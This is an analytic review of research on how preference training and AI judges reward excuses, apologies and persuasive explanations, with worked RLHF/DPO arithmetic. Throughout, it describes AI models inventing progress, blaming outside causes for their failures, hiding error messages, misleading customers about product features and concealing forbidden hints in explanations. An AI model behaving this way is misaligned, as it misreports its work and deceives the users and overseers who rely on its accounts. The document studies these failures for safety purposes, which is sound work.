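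Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the preference to how models usually refuse unsafe requests. Refusals often begin with an apology, so apologies and safe replies tend to occur together. A judge that has learned this correlation can do well on ordinary data by checking for an apology, and will go wrong only when unsafe text follows one. Comparing its verdicts with people's may not reveal the problem. If most safe replies in the test data contain an apology, a judge that detects apologies will agree with people about as well as one that detects unsafe content.

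The effect was much smaller when the replies came from two different models, as they would in a normal evaluation. Adding the apology to one model's replies changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points, again for GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-4o, the net preference was 83 points between near-identical replies, but the win rate shifted by only 13 points between different models' replies. For Mistral Large, the figures were 39 and 1. When replies are nearly identical, the apology is the only thing a judge can use to choose, but replies from different models usually differ in more important ways that often decide the verdict.

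Preference pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since two attempts at a repair from the same model may contain almost the same code.

### Claims that support the work and claims that admit weakness

The four studies fit together fairly well if we consider what each remark gives the judge reason to believe. Plain explanations give it reason to think that an answer is right. Invented progress makes a failed run look complete, and blaming the website makes the agent's mistakes look like someone else's. The sentence before the unsafe text is worded as an apology, but it presents the reply as a refusal, as a safe reply would often be, without admitting any fault in it. In these studies, such remarks tended to earn better grades, while the hardship plea, which conceded a weakness, tended to earn worse ones.

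This would explain why the excuse in the rewritten web records worked and the hardship plea mostly failed. The records attributed difficulties along the way to outside trouble and presented the outcome as satisfactory, while the plea left the solution itself in doubt.

Claims of authority are an exception. They support the work, but GPT-4o gave mathematics solutions that included them lower average scores on five of the six problem sets. GPT-4o also chose one model's replies 7 points less often when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an invented source to them. Some judges evidently discount supporting claims that look like name-dropping. There is even less evidence about admissions, because the hardship plea is the only explicit one in the four studies.

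When a judge lowers its score because the writer admits a limitation, the new score may be more accurate. The solutions in the mathematics study were wrong, but the judges gave them average scores between 2.58 and 4.40 out of 5. The writer would still have scored higher by not mentioning the limitation, so even a judge that is not easily misled can discourage honest error reports.

In the failing-test example, the false excuse implies that the repair works, while the honest report says it doesn't. A judge that can't run the test would therefore probably prefer the excuse, although none of these studies tested this with code. A judge that can see the test result might do better, but Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini accepted some of the excuses even though they had screenshots of the failures.

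More recent judges may be harder to sway. The two exceptions in Cai and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were among the newest it included, while the model that most strongly preferred an apology was first released in 2023. But GPT-5.4 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash both rejected fewer wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. Developers who need millions of verdicts have a good reason to choose cheaper judges, so they may not use the best judge available for training.

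### Attempts to protect judges

The simplest protection is to warn the judge. Cai and colleagues tested this with ten judges. Persuasive explanations had reduced the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%. Adding a sentence warning that the explanation might bias the judge raised the rate to only 25.3%, and a warning about persuasion had about the same effect. Hwang and colleagues told the smaller Qwen model to ignore attempts at persuasion. This weakened some appeals, including the one to consistency, but did little against appeals to identity or reciprocity.

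A warning worked better in *Gaming the Judge*, where it also told judges to base their decision on the actions and screenshots. For Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, invented progress raised false positives by 7.5 points without the warning and 3 points with it. The increase fell from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral 12B, a small open-weight model. Telling judges which evidence to use, as well as what to distrust, probably helps, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

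Cai and colleagues had more success when they told judges to be conservative about accepting answers. Rejection of wrong answers rose from 24.4% to 30.4%, recovering 6 of the nearly 16 points lost, while rejection of right answers rose from 11.3% to 14.3%. Results varied widely between judges. One version of Gemma 3 became stricter than it had been without explanations, while a small InternVL model did not improve. Asking judges to work out their own answer first raised the average rejection of wrong answers to 27.5%. Asking them to summarise the explanation made no useful difference.

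Longer reasoning had mixed results. In the mathematics study, asking the smaller Qwen model to reason step by step tended to make the appeals more effective, because the model often worked the persuasive language into its justification for the score. *Gaming the Judge* found some benefit from letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer, although the gains from confident wording shrank again at the largest reasoning budgets. Taking the majority of many verdicts from one judge also helped a little. With invented progress, GPT-4o's false positive rate fell from about 93% above its normal level with 4 verdicts to about 84% above it with 32.

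Combining different models can cancel out biases they don't share. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant formed a jury from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. The jury's majority vote was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges were, but the apology still affected it. The researchers also chose the members based on their results in the same tests, so the jury might do less well on new material.

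Measures that make AI judges harder to fool often make them reject more successful work too. In *Gaming the Judge*, such measures lowered the share of successful runs that judges passed by 10 to 20 points. Hiding the agent's thoughts kept them from misleading the judge, but it also lowered o4-mini's pass rate for successful runs by more than 13 points, probably because the actions were harder to interpret without them. The researchers concluded that these measures mainly made judges stricter without improving their ability to recognise success.

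The researchers reported these results for invented progress and confident wording, but not for blaming the website. A warning to check the evidence might not have changed the verdict on the Phuket run, since Gemini 2.5 Flash already recognised that the agent had not found a hotel. A rubric that required the hotel's name would address the judge's mistake more directly. *Gaming the Judge* tested a similar kind of rubric, which listed key points for each task, but only against invented progress, where it helped some judges much more than others.

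## How a rater's preference becomes a model's habit

Human raters and AI judges sometimes favour a flawed answer because of the explanation that comes with it. Even a slight preference, such as six choices in ten, can lead a model to give that kind of explanation in most of its flawed answers, but it can also have almost no effect. The equations behind preference-based training predict which will happen, at least in an idealised case.

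### From choices to rewards

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score, the reward r, and assumes that a rater's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A wins 50% of the time if the rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 95% if its reward is three points higher.

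Raters supply choices, so developers have to work backwards to the rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual method, which is to adjust the reward model until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters compare the same two kinds of answer many times and choose one of them in a share p of cases, the best fit is the reward difference that predicts exactly that share:

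r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of choosing A, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp.

Suppose raters compare two copies of the same broken function, one with a false excuse for the failed test and one without. The numbers are illustrative. If raters choose the copy with the excuse 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the excuse adds ln(1.5) = 0.405 points of reward. If they choose that copy 45% of the time, the excuse subtracts 0.201 points.

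This calculation does not depend on whether the excuse is true, so true and false excuses earn the same reward if raters cannot tell them apart.

### From rewards to behaviour

With the penalty for moving away from the starting model included, training looks for the policy with the highest value of:

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving, so a small β allows large changes. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution:

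new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The new odds of an excuse are the old odds multiplied by exp(0.405 / β). Since 0.405 is the logarithm of the raters' odds, this multiplier equals the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

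With β = 0.1, training therefore multiplies the odds of an excuse by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model attaches an excuse to 2% of its flawed answers, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 58 to 49, which means about 54% of flawed answers now carry an excuse. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5² = 2.25, and the rate rises to about 4.4%. The table shows the results for other preferences, all starting from 2%.

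| Raters choose the excused copy | Final rate of excuses, β = 0.5 | Final rate of excuses, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 52% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 55% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 54% |
| 70% | 10% | 99% |

With β = 0.1, even a 52% preference more than doubles the rate. The same process almost eliminates excuses if raters slightly dislike them.

The penalty explains why the rate in the main example stops at 54%. Putting an excuse on every flawed answer would add the full 0.405 points, but the penalty would subtract 0.391. At 54%, the excuses add 0.219 points and the penalty subtracts 0.143, which leaves the largest net gain.

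These figures assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, training has reached the optimum, and the two copies differ only in the excuse. Real training usually meets none of these conditions fully. It may stop early, and an excuse also makes an answer longer, which can raise or lower the reward for other reasons. The figures are therefore more useful for showing how sensitive the result is than for predicting what any particular model will do.

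Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO aims at the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

### Excuses compete with repairs

Training also rewards correct answers, which gives the model an incentive to fix flaws, but rewarding excuses weakens that incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1.0 and a flawed one with no excuse earns 0, so fixing the flaw gains 1.0. If an excuse raises the flawed answer's reward to 0.405, fixing the flaw gains only 0.595. With these rewards, raters would prefer the correct answer to the flawed one 73% of the time without the excuse, but only 64% of the time with it.

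How much this matters depends on how often the starting model answers correctly. On a task it gets right half the time, a reward gap of 0.595 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer over an excused one by about 380, leaving almost no flawed answers. On a hard task it gets right once in 10,000 attempts, training would raise the share of correct answers to 69% if excuses received no reward, but only to 51% if they received a reward of 0.405.

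Even that is probably optimistic, because the starting model produces about 200 excused failures for every correct answer on this task. The training algorithm would have many chances to strengthen the excuses before the model produced a repair.

### Why a sensible preference can stop working

Preferring explained answers makes sense as long as they are more likely to be correct. Suppose a model gives 70 correct answers and 30 flawed ones. It explains 42 of the correct answers and 6 of the flawed ones, perhaps because it explains more readily when the task is easy for it. An explained answer is then correct in 42 of 48 cases, or 88%, and an unexplained one in 28 of 52, or 54%. A rater who cannot check the work does best by choosing the explained answer.

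The reward model learns this preference and gives explained answers higher scores. The policy can raise its scores by solving more tasks or by explaining more answers, and explaining is usually easier. If it eventually explains every answer but solves no more tasks than before, explained answers are correct only 70% of the time, the same as the overall rate. A reward model fitted to the earlier choices still gives higher scores for explanations.

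This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues describe how this usually happens. Early in training, high scores go along with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable and depend most on surface features. Excuses that are rare at the start fit this description well, because the reward model's training data contains few of them, and most of those came from a model that had not yet been optimised against it.

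Collecting new comparisons from the updated policy would help only if raters learned which explained answers were wrong. Otherwise, they have no reason to change a rule that used to work well for them.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of raters who see only part of what happens, such as a log, while the AI system sees everything. The rater considers what might have produced that log, gives each possibility a probability, and judges the work by its expected value. The rater is otherwise close to ideal and cares about the right things. Training treats the rater's judgments as if the rater had seen everything, so it maximises how good the work looks to the rater.

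Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also turn off error messages during the CUDA installation. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the work is worth 1 point less than it would be after a visible failure, because people dislike hidden failures.

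If a log mentions only the driver, a rater cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install CUDA or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the rater thinks these two possibilities are equally likely.

| Assistant's method | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves error messages on | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Switches error messages off | 3.0 | 4.5 |

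Training selects for hiding errors because it looks better to the rater, even though it is worse. Leaving error messages on would look better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained on simulated choices, the learned behaviour switched at exactly the predicted point.

They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The policy makes the rater overestimate its work by more than the truly best policy would, and looks better as a result. Their definition does not require intent to deceive.

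The other failure is *overjustification*, in which the policy keeps the rater from underestimating it but does worse work as a result. In another example, the assistant installs Python and then the NumPy package. A successful NumPy installation normally prints no message. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to show that it succeeded, but the rater dislikes long logs, which lower the score by one point. If the rater assumes that no message usually means the assistant did not try to install NumPy, training selects the long log, although a quiet installation would have been better.

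Lang and colleagues prove that one or both of these failures must occur whenever training under a limited view leads to a policy that is not truly the best. The proof assumes that what happened determines what the rater sees, and that the truly best policy does not also look best. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, this difference is larger, so the overestimate must be larger or the underestimate smaller.

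In the failing-test example, silently handing over the broken function resembles switching off the error messages. A false excuse also makes the work look better than it is. It would count as deceptive inflation if the theory covered excuses, but Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the computer. They mention an AI system that reports its own results as a further problem and don't include it in the theory. A rater who believes what the assistant writes is presumably easier to mislead than one who reads a log, so excuses are probably a bigger problem than the theory implies.

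If raters distrust short answers, a model may learn a less obvious counterpart to overjustification, in which it attaches long accounts of everything it tried. Although truthful, these accounts would make the answer worse by taking effort away from the repair or wasting the reader's time.

The gap between appearance and reality disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the policy behaves. Such a rater would know how often a log without error messages follows a failure and would discount it by the right amount on average. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They also tried building the rater's beliefs into the training calculation, which fixed three of their four test cases. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same with or without error messages, so the rater's choices could not show how to value the two separately.

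### The condition for amplification

The arithmetic above treats all excuses as equally persuasive. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a condition that works when rewards vary from one answer to another. They apply it to agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, including excuses:

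change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) among the starting model's answers that show it, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. (Shapira and colleagues' β is the inverse of β here, so a larger value means stronger optimisation.) In the example of the broken function, m₁ is 58, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.13. The formula gives a rise of 52 percentage points, from 2% to 54%, as before.

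Training makes excuses more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When training is weak, this means excuses spread if they earn more reward on average. As training gets stronger, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards in each group, so the most persuasive excuses matter much more than typical ones.

The average reward depends in turn on the raters. The reward model can learn how much to reward an excuse only from pairs in which one answer has an excuse and the other does not. Shapira and colleagues average the log odds that raters prefer the answer with the excuse over such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, answers with excuses get a higher reward on average exactly when this number is positive. It can be negative even if raters choose the answer with the excuse most of the time, because a few strong preferences against excuses can outweigh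 many weak preferences for them.

Suppose nine excuses in ten are plausible, and raters prefer answers with those excuses to answers without any 60% of the time. The tenth is blatant, and raters prefer the answer containing it only 1% of the time. Answers with excuses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, so their average reward is slightly lower than that of answers without excuses. Extremely weak training would make excuses a little rarer. With β = 0.1, however, they would rise from 2% to about 51% of flawed answers, because training multiplies the odds of a plausible excuse by 58 and nearly eliminates blatant ones. Raters could therefore penalize blatant excuses severely and still end up with a model that often makes plausible ones.

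The emphasis on high rewards can also favour honesty. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which answers with an undesirable behaviour always earn 1 and most others earn 0, but a rare few earn much more. If excuses always earned 1 and honest reports earned 0 except for 1% that earned 3, perhaps because careful raters valued them highly, training would favour excuses at β = 1 and honest reports at β = 0.1.

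Real choices may not fit a single score per answer. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the reward model can then only approximate these choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the approximation reverses the sign of the preference. They also prove that this cannot happen if the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors. For instance, if all the choice probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, an average bias of 0.405 keeps its sign as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 6.5 percentage points on average.

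They tested three public reward models for this bias, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's earlier answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrective ones. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The instructions used to produce the agreeing answers also asked the model to justify them, so differences in style may explain some of the gap in scores.

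### When excuses should not spread

The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the starting model never makes excuses or already excuses every flaw. But training can make even rare excuses much more common. With β = 0.1 and a 60% preference for excuses, the share of flawed answers that contain them rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

The preference data may also contain too few useful pairs. If the starting model excuses 2% of its flawed answers, only about 4% of pairs of flawed answers will have an excuse in just one of the two. A thousand pairs of flawed answers would therefore yield about 39 useful comparisons, and the estimated value of an excuse would have a standard error of about 0.33, nearly as large as the value of 0.405. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.10.

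Training on too few pairs can still change the model's behavior. An estimate that is 0.2 too high by chance has the same effect on training as a real 55% preference, which raised the rate from 2% to 13% in the table. A reward model may also apply what it has learned from other text, such as a general preference for confident explanations, to excuses it has hardly seen.

Raters who can check the work provide better protection, and only some raters need to check. Suppose raters who rerun the test choose the false excuse 10% of the time, while the others choose it 60% of the time. If one rater in five reruns the test, the overall share falls to 50% and the excuse has no advantage. If three in ten do, the share falls to 45%, and with β = 0.1 excuses drop from 2% to 0.3% of flawed answers. Raters who cannot check but dislike excuses, perhaps because they find them long-winded, would have the same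 effect if they also brought the share down to 45%. But they might also dislike honest error reports, which a rater who reruns the test can tell apart from false excuses.

Checking protects only against excuses that raters can check. If a reward model learns to penalise false claims about tests but reward false claims about slow websites, which are harder to refute, training will lead the model being trained to blame slow websites instead.

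## Training experiments on persuasive and self-justifying explanations

The equations predict what training will do if raters favour excuses. The experiments in this section tested this indirectly, by training or selecting models for high ratings and then examining their explanations. Most of these explanations argue for a wrong answer or hide where an answer came from. A direct test would train one model on ratings that favour excused failures and another on ratings that don't, then count the excuses each makes. Apart from one study of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, the experiments trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading assistants have.

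### Convincing answers and correct ones

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human preference ratings are a source of sycophancy. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

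In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for comment. The researchers took the most persuasive of 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and compared it with two kinds of correction. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false reply, but the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers who could not look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

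The 95% figure is close to a worst case because it compares a short correction with the best of thousands of attempts at persuasion. Still, given the contrast between bare and explained corrections, an honest error report containing only "this is wrong" may score much lower with a reward model than one explaining what went wrong and why.

During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began. However, using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model made such repetition less common. These results don't concern excuses, because the sycophantic replies side with the user and admit no fault that would need explaining.

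Later work suggests that raters prefer agreement less strongly and less consistently than is commonly believed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how much answers agreed with the user in three human preference datasets, one of which Sharma and colleagues had also used.

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
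|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, which makes much of it reasonable. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Preferences evidently depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to do, and any preference for excuses probably does too.

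A weak preference can still matter after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the crowd workers' comparisons, close to the 60% preference that made a rare habit common in the previous section's calculation. The comparison is loose, because real answers differ in many ways besides agreeableness.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge reward agreement. Rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than matching rubrics that played them down. That is a small effect given that the values were chosen to produce one, although the training lasted only 1,000 steps. Rubrics built on randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in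 others.

### Higher approval without better work

Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. In the first task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a reading question and argued for its choice. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset and covered passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second task, a coding model wrote programs to solve hard problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

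The models were trained with three different rewards. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for the problem, which approximated the simple checks people had made in the pilot study. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

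People then judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per QuALITY question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

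| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, earlier judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the first reward and by 18.3 on APPS. On APPS, approval and rating errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the first QuALITY reward, rating errors rose much more than approval. If correctness had not changed, there would have been about 11 more wrong approvals and 5 more wrong rejections per 100 answers, so training also made some right answers harder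 to recognise.

Carelessness does not explain the errors. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Training made the model's arguments more persuasive. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and the evidence it invented was often irrelevant. After training, it argued consistently and invented better evidence. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model claimed that publishers would gain money and supplied made-up quotations with figures for national economies. An evaluator agreed, citing the "statement and statistics".

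After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator found its mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

To find out whether the rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded only for correctness. People judged these models on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than in the main experiment. The QuALITY explanations were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. This is consistent with the idea that models learn persuasive arguments when persuasion is rewarded. It does not mean that rewarding correctness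 produces honest explanations, since the reward did not depend on the explanations.

The QuALITY arguments persuasively support wrong answers. They are not excuses, which would involve admitting a fault and then explaining it away. The programs came without commentary, so they show only that training can make faulty work harder to check.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since weakened the QuALITY result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward it for sounding right without any way to check it against the story.

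The model in training had a similar problem because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86 to 88% of the questions were no longer answerable. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could not learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by making better arguments.

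The researchers then gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Accuracy did not fall in that last run, so Chandna and colleagues concluded that the reward hacking had already disappeared. They defined reward hacking narrowly, as reward rising while accuracy falls. The original claim requires only that approval rise without a matching rise in accuracy. Only human evaluators could have shown whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human studies. They also did not rerun the other QuALITY experiment, though its reward model was not given the story either.

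They raised a milder objection to the programming experiment, for which they did no retraining. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings. A 384-token limit on the programs may also have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why people found it hard to read.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the design by saying that shortened texts and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation, and that the human judges in an earlier study of AI debate had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table in the paper does list the reward models' inputs without the story. But it also leaves the story out of the inputs for the trained model, which did receive part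 of it, so a reader could hardly have spotted the problem.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model but weak for the model in training. A rater with three minutes cannot read 5,000 tokens carefully, so a reward that depends on how an argument sounds is not absurd. But a developer would normally make sure a model can see the text it has to answer questions about.

No one has refuted the human measurements, in which people with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. But this evidence does not support the claim that standard RLHF causes this on QuALITY. The QuALITY result is better read as showing what happens when a model cannot do the task and its grader cannot check the work. That situation is uncommon in reading comprehension with a modern model. It may be more common in difficult programming, where an assistant can fail to repair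 a function and the rater cannot run it. The APPS result is better supported because its reward came from running the code, but it has no explanations to study.

### When the model has the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop called Marketplace, a model learned to mislead even though it could see the product details. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards whether it is true. In the simulation, a customer who could see only prices asked for a particular feature. The assistant's private notes listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or left the matter open.

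| Assistant's notes on the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B, and Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. In one conversation, a customer insisted on an OLED screen, but the notes did not give the panel type for two of the three televisions. Before RLHF, Llama 2 told the customer this and offered to look for other televisions. After RLHF, it suggested that the two televisions might have "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors".

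Training did not seem to confuse the models about the facts. Liang and colleagues asked them multiple-choice questions and read off the probability they gave to each statement. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts that statement to the customer. The index is near 0 if the assertions follow the probabilities or consistently reverse them, as in systematic lying, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The models still had much of the relevant information, but their claims depended on it less.

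An AI judge also counted four kinds of misleading language in the shop and in BullshitEval, a collection of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants give advice or recommend products.

| Type | Meaning | Increase after RLHF, Marketplace | Increase after RLHF, BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% |
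| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% |

The increases were far smaller outside the shop setting in which the models were trained. The labels are also rough, since people in the human studies that checked them agreed with one another little more often than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18). The figures on claims about features are more dependable, because the notes show whether a claim had any basis.

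Paltering also became more harmful. On the study's scale for the value of a customer's purchase, it was associated with a loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, when it was the most damaging of the four. This is a bad sign for excuses, which can also mislead by omission. For example, an assistant might blame a real timeout without mentioning that it ignored a local copy of the documentation.

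Even so, these replies are mostly sales talk rather than excuses, since the assistant has no failure of its own to explain. Weasel words can work as disclaimers, but Liang and colleagues did not test whether a model that plays down a product's missing feature also plays down its own mistakes. The reward was based on the customer's immediate satisfaction, which may turn to regret once the product arrives. Chandna and colleagues accept that real products optimised for user feedback have misled people, but argue that feedback from paid annotators is different.

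### Explanations that leave out the real reason

An explanation can mislead even when the answer is right, if it hides how the model reached that answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* with two tasks that offered a forbidden hint. In "Math Book", a Llama model was told to solve a mathematics problem without using the solution included in its prompt. In "BiasQA", it was told to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun without relying on stereotypes about the profession mentioned.

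To test whether the model had used the hint, the researchers removed it and asked again. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or a word such as "toolmaker" with "person". If the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the hint was present, and its explanation did not mention the hint, they counted the explanation as unfaithful, meaning it did not reflect what had produced the answer.

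The reward models gave full credit to correct answers that used the book without saying so, but lower scores to correct answers whose explanations disclosed using it. This gave the model an incentive to leave the book out of its explanations. When one reward model picked the best of 16 attempts, accuracy on Math Book rose from 75.2% for a single attempt to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

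That rise in accuracy doesn't prove more cheating, because picking the best of 16 answers also raises accuracy when the model doesn't have the solution. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. BiasQA gives clearer evidence. There, the effect of naming the profession on stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but explanations did not mention the profession correspondingly more often.

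Ferreira and colleagues then used the reward models to build preference pairs and trained the model on them with DPO. As a possible remedy, if removing the hint changed the answer, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the text the reward model read. In a stricter version, they added it only if the hint had also moved the answer in the expected direction. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations when the trained model gave its single most likely response.

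| Task and reward model | Before training | Ordinary training | Sentence added if the answer changed | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, smaller | 24.8% | 25.7% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| Math Book, larger | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| BiasQA, smaller | 13.7% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| BiasQA, larger | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

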